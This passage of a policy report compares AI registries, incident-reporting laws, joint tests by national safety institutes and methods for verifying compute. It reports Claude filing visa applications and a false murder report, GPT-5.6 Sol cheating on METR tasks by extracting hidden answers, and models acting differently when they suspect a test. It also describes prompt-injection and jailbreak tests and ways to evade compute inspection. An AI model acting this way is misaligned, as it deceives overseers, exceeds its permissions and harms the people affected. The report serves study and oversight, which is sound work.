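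The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, using criteria such as benchmark results, parameter count and number of users. This lets the Commission cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

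The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 doesn't specify what the list must include about each model, so names alone might satisfy it. After notifying the Commission, a provider doesn't need approval to release a model, though the Commission has separate powers to test models and fine their providers.

The EU's other record is a database of high-risk AI systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Convergence Analysis described it as a fairly lightweight contact directory that accompanies much more extensive duties. An entry might describe a tool that ranks job applicants, whatever the size of its underlying model. Most entries will be public, with a restricted section for areas such as policing and migration. The EU has postponed the duties on these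 systems to December 2027, so for now the notification of general-purpose models matters much more.

### Federal reporting in the United States

The US federal government required developers of frontier models to report on them before the EU did, but later dropped the requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No model had crossed the training threshold at the time, though a cluster of that size would reach it in less than 12 days at full theoretical speed. According to Convergence Analysis, developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests.

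In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some AI developers to report safety information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy. Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024) notes that a spokesperson declined to say which companies had to comply. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that the government was within its mandate to collect data on the industry, but that the case based on foreign adversaries was weaker. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

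A federal duty to report incidents may be returning. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. The following Friday it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to CNA. Anthropic had just disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website and sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a murder, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

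The task force called reporting a national security duty but named no sanctions and no way to monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A week later its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. As of December 2026, the announcement amounts to a strongly worded instruction, and a company that ignored it might face political trouble but no stated penalty.

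### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to register themselves or their models.

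Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill introduced that year, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This could also be useful outside California, because a regulator who receives an audit from another state or country needs a way to check whether the auditor is competent and independent.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register, which California's SB 53 does not. They must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, with an office called DIGIT inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The state legislature amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53, as Davis Polk describes, and the two laws now use the same compute and revenue thresholds. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the compute figure includes fine-tuning and other later training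 by the developer.

Registration under New York's RAISE Act requires little information. The developer files a disclosure statement with its identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the office's costs. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) adds that developers must renew the statement at least every two years, or whenever ownership changes. A new model doesn't require a new statement, so the registry lists frontier developers but not their models.

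Officials learn about the models through other disclosures. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version. Large developers must also send DIGIT quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These summaries partly fill the gap that McKernon and colleagues left for unreleased models, although developers write the summaries themselves.

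Developers must report critical incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, and to public safety authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports, and DIGIT will publish a yearly summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state attorney general can sue large developers over missing reports or false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with $500 million in revenue. The state may also take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

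Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to the California law, but with independent compliance audits. Officials could learn more from those audits than from New York's disclosure statement, because someone other than the developer would examine the evidence.

All three state laws could face a federal challenge. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The state duties would be easier to defend if Congress passed no law on the subject, but companies can't count on the present rules lasting.

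### The duties compared

| Regime | What the record covers | Trigger | Timing | Public access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm registry | Algorithm used in a service | Influence over public opinion or capacity for social mobilisation | Within 10 working days after launch | Filing number and published summary | 10,000–100,000 yuan; suspension of updates |
| China: generative AI filing and registration | Service, or app that calls a filed model | Public service that generates content | In practice, before launch | Service or app name and number | Correction order; suspension of service |
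| EU: notification | Model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Within 2 weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | List of models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: high-risk database | AI system | Sensitive use, such as hiring | Before the system goes on the market, from December 2027 | Mostly open | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
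| California: SB 53 | No registry; reports from developers | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | Frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | By 1 January 2027, then every 2 years or on change of ownership | Frameworks, model reports and yearly incident summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

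### One model under all the regimes

The example model from the previous section takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ of post-training. Its developer, an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains it in 2027 and wants to offer it as a chatbot in the EU, China and all three states. If the initial training takes 90 days at a steady pace, it uses 10²⁴ FLOP a day and passes the EU threshold after ten days. The company would know this when planning the run, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

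The model passes 10²⁶ FLOP only halfway through post-training. But New York's definition also covers a developer that intends to use that much compute, so the company can't wait until then to register. If it registered in January 2027 because of an earlier model, it has nothing to add to its registration. Its quarterly summaries would cover any catastrophic risks it assesses while its own staff use the new model.

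When a company releases a model, New York accepts a published system card or model card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The company can use the same card for California. It could probably use much of the text in Illinois too, although an outside auditor would have to examine the company's compliance there. The card wouldn't replace the EU notification, which would have been due months earlier.

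The company would have to complete a separate filing in China before launch. Chinese officials would want to know how the chatbot handles prohibited content, which the American reports don't cover. The company could reuse its descriptions of the model and the training data if it was willing to share those details with a foreign government.

Suppose a small firm uses the model's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants. New York imposes no duties on the firm, because companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the firm offered the tool to the public in China, it would normally register the tool with the local office. In the EU, the tool would go into the high-risk database, but not onto the list of models.

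Changing the facts would also change which records include the model. With half the compute, it wouldn't be covered by the American state laws but would still need an EU notification and a Chinese filing. If the company earned $400 million a year instead of $2 billion, it wouldn't have to register in New York, although it would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. And if it never released the model to the public, China's filing rules wouldn't apply.

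A single filing would help most after an incident, when a company has little time to fill in five forms. If the model broke into a hospital's network, New York would allow 72 hours to report it, or 24 if patients were in imminent danger. The EU requires a report of a serious incident "without undue delay". China gives most network operators four hours to report a relatively major cybersecurity incident, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A report sent to every authority within four hours would meet all the fixed deadlines, but it would contain little more than the time and place of the incident. A sensible common form would let the company send a short notice first and add its findings later.

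### How far apart the records are

The American records are the easiest to combine. California and New York already share their thresholds, and Davis Polk notes that DIGIT can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. If the task force produces a proper federal reporting system in 2027, one report to the federal government could satisfy New York as well. California would need to accept it too, and companies would still have to register in New York.

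Linking the American and European records is harder, although the thresholds help a little. Any model above New York's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, provided both count the same operations. EU notifications could therefore identify every model above New York's threshold that is also headed for the European market, but New York's records would omit many models above the EU's threshold. Before it could record this information, New York would need to add a field for models to its registry.

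China's records have much less in common with American and European ones. A number on a Chinese app shows that the service has gone through a national filing or local registration, but not whether the underlying model could help somebody build a weapon. American and European officials therefore have little reason to accept that number in place of their own checks. The Chinese regulator has no reason to accept a safety framework that does not cover political content.

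A single filing accepted by every government is therefore a distant prospect, but a shared index would be feasible much sooner. Developers would give each model one permanent identifier and put it on the EU notification, the Chinese filing and the reports they publish in the United States. Officials could then find out where else a model was on record without seeing another government's confidential papers. The identifier would have to refer to a particular version of the weights, because a product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. None of the laws compared here requires such an identifier.

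## National safety institutes and the network that links them

A shared index would help officials find a model, but somebody would still have to test it. Government safety institutes now do most of that testing. Ten countries and blocs have linked their institutes in an international network, which has published three joint tests. These tests are useful evidence on the second of the five premises because they show what happens when several governments try to measure the same model.

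### From a model's arrival to the report

An institute can download an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. When the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, they had access for only a limited period, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that many rigorous audits need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers to prompts.

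The evaluators then choose tests that fit the question they want to answer. The UK institute studies, among other things, how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether it can copy itself or carry out AI research alone. For o1, the US and UK institutes divided the work and ran complementary tests.

A model's first score often understates what it can do. It may fail a hacking task when given a one-line instruction but succeed with clearer instructions, a programming tool or more attempts. Evaluators search for the model's best performance through a process called capability elicitation. They usually do several rounds, and they keep logs to tell a real failure from a fault in their own software.

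The US and UK institutes gave OpenAI their findings before o1's release. Sharing findings at this stage gives a developer the chance to fix a safeguard, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Institutes don't publish everything they learn. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons. Publishing the questions could enable misuse, and it could also spoil the test, because later models might learn the answers in training.

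### Four institutes compared

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before release, advises ministers and funds outside research.

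The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, so its resources are hard to compare with the British institute's budget. Its access to companies' models began in 2024 with two memoranda, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American institute was also officially tasked with helping to develop standards. When Fort compared the institutes in 2024, most of the others had no such task.

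Australia's institute reportedly has about one-sixteenth of the British budget, which would be roughly £4.1 million a year. That ratio is less certain than the British figure and may not count everyone who does the institute's work. Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for a joint test in early 2025, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Even on a small budget, Australia ran models itself in two of the joint tests.

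Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of it having dedicated computing capacity. Its documented access to the models came through the joint tests, with no stated right to continue afterwards. Kenya might therefore have to wait for the next joint exercise to retest a model that its developer has updated, whereas Britain could repeat the test at the time of the update.

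### The Network's launch

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some took part through a government office because they had no separate institute.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

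- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to interpreting the results
- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

The members wrote that they "plan" and "intend" to do these things, often "as appropriate", and none of this obliges a member to run a test or accept another member's result. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* also reports more than $11 million for research on synthetic content and a joint statement on risk assessment, both announced for the launch.

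### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two models as agents; two in the cyber tests; names withheld |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | Five kinds of harmful request; hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
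| Members taking part | Three led, with input from others | 10 | 9, without the United States |

The November 2024 pilot was about testing methods. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the same open-weight model on public tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the United States 96.4 per cent.

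The teams shared their code and logs to find out why. They traced most of the gap to differences in output parsing (how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text) and in the limit on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent, while Britain's was 94.8, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

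In the reading test, the teams chose different prompts on purpose. The scores combine how much of each answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes:

| Institute | Prompting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

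None of these scores is wrong, but if a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. A common standard would have to specify how much effort evaluators should put into prompting the model. The highest score is usually the best measure of a dangerous capability, because a determined attacker will also work on the prompt. The score from basic instructions may be more informative about a product's everyday reliability.

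#### Harmful requests in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions). Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

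Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Safeguards outside English were usually slightly weaker, and weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

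The automated grader's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. When a user asked about running a DNA test on another man's lock of hair, the model mentioned legal issues and explained what the test would need. The grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer didn't.

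Local law can also change the correct answer. Canada's reviewers noted that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so complying with some prompts meant to test for infringement was no longer illegal. A test of intellectual property therefore can't have one answer key for every country. Tests of whether a model will help with nerve gas should have fewer such problems, which makes them better candidates for a global standard.

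The exercise also included hacking tests, with 40 agentic tasks and more than 130,000 prompts. This time the members agreed on the prompts before starting. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved much of the time that reconciling results had taken in the pilot.

#### Agents and hacking

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks, and gave each agent simulated tools so that it could not cause real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. There were 156 tasks in each language.

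*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one. Failures included refusals of innocent tasks as well as harmful acts, and in English about 30 per cent of innocent tasks ended in technical failure. A single pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish harmful behaviour from incompetence. A future standard should report the two separately, since a more competent agent could fail fewer tasks and still do more damage.

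Grading was also harder. Two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

Britain led the hacking tests. It ran them with two other members, Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members gave two open models 119 tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time.

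Most small changes did not matter much, although the pilot might have led the testers to expect otherwise. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text one model could process hardly improved its results, even though the model had reached the old limit in 81 per cent of its failures on the harder collection. The choice of collection mattered most. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. South Korea had also varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant difference. Evaluators evidently can't know in advance which settings will matter, so a standard should require them to report all the main ones.

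Repetition mattered as well. On 45 of the 79 easier tasks, one of the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 20 per cent of independent attempts. An institute that reports the average will publish 20 per cent. If it counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts works, the expected figure is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. Two governments could run identical tests on this model and publish figures that look impossible to reconcile.

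### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea, Japan and the EU office ran tests or variations at some point. The record shows no model runs by Kenya or Canada.

Kenya's part grew from checking Kiswahili answers in February 2025 to writing ten new fraud tasks, and the tools for them, by July. The lead institute still ran and scored those tasks. Canada is a rich country and had a similar role, so money alone doesn't explain the division of labour. The documents can't show whether either country wanted to do more.

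A government that only translated the prompts and checked the answers has to trust that the lead institute ran the model properly, and the pilot showed that even a capable institute can get this wrong. The AI judges in July 2025 were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Shared results would be easier to trust if at least one other member reran a sample of every joint test on its own equipment, as Australia and Japan did with the Mandarin and Japanese prompts in February 2025.

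Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test after July 2025. The Network has since put more of its visible effort into written guidance.

### The new name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

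The published texts give some support to the view that the change narrowed the Network's mandate. The 2024 mission statement included suggesting solutions to the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is about measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI, and uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

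The members say the new name reflects their changing priorities and the need for evaluation to keep pace with AI. Their record supports this explanation. The joint tests concentrated on methods from the start, and the pilot's organisers said they weren't looking for new safety results. Work on dangerous capabilities has continued under the new name.

The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a new team on criminal misuse and partnerships with the Home Office and a defence laboratory. But the institute still lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control among its research areas, so an institute's name is weak evidence of what it does.

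On balance, the renaming narrowed the Network's stated purpose more than its work. This could matter later, because a network for measurement can agree on how to count successful break-ins without discussing how many should be allowed. The 2024 statement didn't promise such limits either, but it made it easier for members who wanted limits to ask for them.

### The first guidance document

The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, as they completed their first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its four parts:

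- defining what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable tests
- making results comparable, through the model's settings and the scoring rules
- improving capability elicitation in repeated rounds
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding faults

Much of this advice follows from the joint tests. The parts on settings and scoring address the kind of problem that made Singapore's mathematics result differ from the American one. The document builds on NIST guidance and is meant for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. Following it is voluntary, but an audit firm might do so because its clients could then compare its results with those of other firms.

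Three members published papers on related questions at about the same time. Canada's paper argued for openness, and Singapore's dealt with testing a whole product instead of only the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test would inform and which results would change it. A registry could use that advice. If no possible result would change what officials do about a model, they should spend the time on another one. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

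### From shared methods to standards

Guidance can become a standard in several ways. Fort's three groups of countries, discussed earlier for their speed and legitimacy, would each give the institutes a different role.

The Seoul signatories' institutes would write standards themselves. The Network already has the same members, except that it includes Kenya and not Germany or Italy. Fort thinks such a group could agree on test methods and safety thresholds, then submit its work to the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Other countries might also copy the standards because they respect the institutes' expertise. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and China might reject standards it had no part in writing. The best-practice document makes a start on test methods but sets no safety thresholds.

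Adding China would make the institutes negotiators. China had no formal safety institute when Fort wrote, so she suggested two of its research bodies, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as possible counterparts. If China disliked joining a group of mostly American allies, the talks could involve only the United States and China. She saw American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main obstacle. She sensibly chose incident response as the subject, because two rivals can agree on whom to call in an emergency without agreeing on what a model may output.

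In the global group, the institutes would mostly give advice. Each country has one representative body in ISO, usually a general standards organisation with little expertise in AI. An institute could advise that body or supply an expert for the technical working groups. Fort worries that national delegations could otherwise rely too heavily on industry for advice. She considers this arrangement the easiest to start, since ISO's AI subcommittee already exists, and the best suited to shared vocabulary and technical interfaces. The subcommittee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024.

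The three could operate side by side. For example, the Network could decide how many attempts an agent gets at a hacking task and revise the number every year. ISO could define the fields for reporting attempts, tools and temperature, since the fields would change more slowly. If ISO also set the number of attempts, its usual five-year revision cycle could leave evaluators using a rule written for much weaker models.

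Shared software may spread common methods faster than any committee. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are evaluation tools that anyone can use, and the network's members ran their joint tests on them. In July 2025 the testers used CAISI's version of one collection of hacking tests, although the United States took no part in the exercise. An institute that adopts shared code also adopts many small decisions about prompts and scoring without formally agreeing to them. That makes results easier to compare, but a fault in the code can produce the same wrong result at every institute that uses it.

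### What the Network lacks

The Network has no legal personality, so it can't sign contracts, employ people or own computers in its own name. Its mission statement describes it as a forum. Britain coordinates the work but can't instruct the other members.

The Network has no laboratory. Members run the tests on their own systems with their own staff, so what the Network can do depends on what they choose to contribute. If Singapore had withdrawn in 2025, the Network would have lost the institute that ran most of the multilingual tests.

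The Network has no right of access to any model. The first two joint tests used models that anyone could download. Individual institutes get access to unreleased models through their own arrangements with developers, and membership of the Network doesn't entitle Kenya to the access that Britain has.

The Network has no power over developers either. It can't order a test, delay a release or require a company to repair a safeguard. In the multilingual and agent tests, the members didn't publish which model got which score, so a customer couldn't use the results to choose a safer model.

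## What testing and inspection can establish

Verification means that someone other than the declaring party checks whether a declaration is true and complete. In debates about AI, the word also covers checking whether a test result supports the claim drawn from it. Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would have to ask whether a developer was hiding a model, a question the Network's members never faced in their joint tests because they picked the models themselves. The events of 2026 also raised the question of whether evaluators can test the most capable models without harming anyone.

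### Finding a model that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into four checks. For declared work, inspectors confirm that the developer ran the training it described and that the resulting model has the required properties. For undeclared work, they look for hidden jobs in known data centres and for data centres they don't know about. A careful violator will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, they will catch that violator about 30 per cent of the time.

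Inspectors look for computing equipment because it is hard to hide. A model's weights fit on a few disks, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory, then visit random samples to confirm that the chips are at their recorded locations.

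Chips already sold are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on a catalogue by the research organisation Epoch AI. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

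Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a site at the satellite limit needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days, to reach New York's threshold. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Developers can also split a training run among several small data centres, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models need less compute. In the eight proposals they reviewed, this search also got less attention than the control of known sites.

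Cloud providers could report large training runs by their customers. Under a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board considered technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the provider would check the notification before renting out the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates providers' records of chip types, hours and power use as usable now because providers already keep them for billing. It predicts that checks on customers' identities will take longer because a customer can divide its work among several providers. These records and checks would not reveal a company training on its own chips.

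On-site inspection requires no new technology, but inspectors must know where the data centre is and have permission to enter. They can count chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does to rule out hidden rooms in nuclear facilities. They can't see what the chips are computing, but they could check a declared training job by rerunning random pieces of it on their own machines and comparing the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic.

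Software has also distinguished AI training from other work by its power use, with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Research continues, though the measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from a single type of chip.

Chips could eventually count their own operations. Estimates cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* put development at 18 months to four years, with another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed about whether hardware checks could ever work between rival states. Some expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions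 of dollars, while others thought it totally impossible.

Whistleblowers can reveal any kind of violation, and governments could set up a programme for them immediately. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. A government running a secret project would choose a small team and vet it for loyalty, so the real chance could be much lower. It will fall further if AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

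| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible with the cooperation of a few manufacturers |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | In use |
| Reports by cloud providers | Large training runs on rented chips | Companies with their own chips; work split among providers | Records exist; checks across providers don't |
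| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips in a known building | Sites that nobody suspects | Needs consent but no new technology |
| Power and traffic monitoring | Undeclared jobs in a known data centre | Unknown sites | Rough power readings now; finer methods still in research |
| Metering inside chips | Total computation on each chip | Older chips | About 5 to 8 years |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation | Small, loyal teams | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

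With most of these methods in place, an outsider would have a fair chance of learning about an undeclared frontier-scale training run, especially a commercial one. Training runs for small models would be harder to detect. The distilled student in the earlier registry example took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which a hundred H100s could do in about ten weeks. Of the methods in the table, only whistleblowing would be likely to reveal a run of that size.

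### What a test score supports

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes several ways a test can mislead. The test may measure something other than the intended property, its setting may differ from real use, or people may draw conclusions that the measurement doesn't support. A standard with a single pass mark can have all of these problems at once.

An evaluation by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, illustrates the problem of measuring the wrong property. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.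 METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under either of the other two. Even under the usual rule, the interval includes 24 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

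How to score cheating depends on what officials are testing for. If they want to know whether a model can do a programmer's job, an answer taken from the test software should count as a failure. If they are worried about hacking, finding a way into the test software is evidence of the skill. A standard should therefore set the scoring rule before the test and require evaluators to publish the cheating rate next to the score. It should also allow a verdict of "inconclusive" that leads to more testing instead of approval.

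Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to predict behaviour in real use from test results. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that the model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

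In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Combining these rates with the Apollo figures gives a rough idea of what awareness could do to a standard. With awareness at 2 per cent, the model's measured unsafe rate would be

0.02 × 24 + 0.98 × 39 ≈ 38.7 per cent

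and with awareness at 20.6 per cent it would be 35.9. If the standard allowed 37 per cent, the model would go from failing to passing without becoming any safer in real use.

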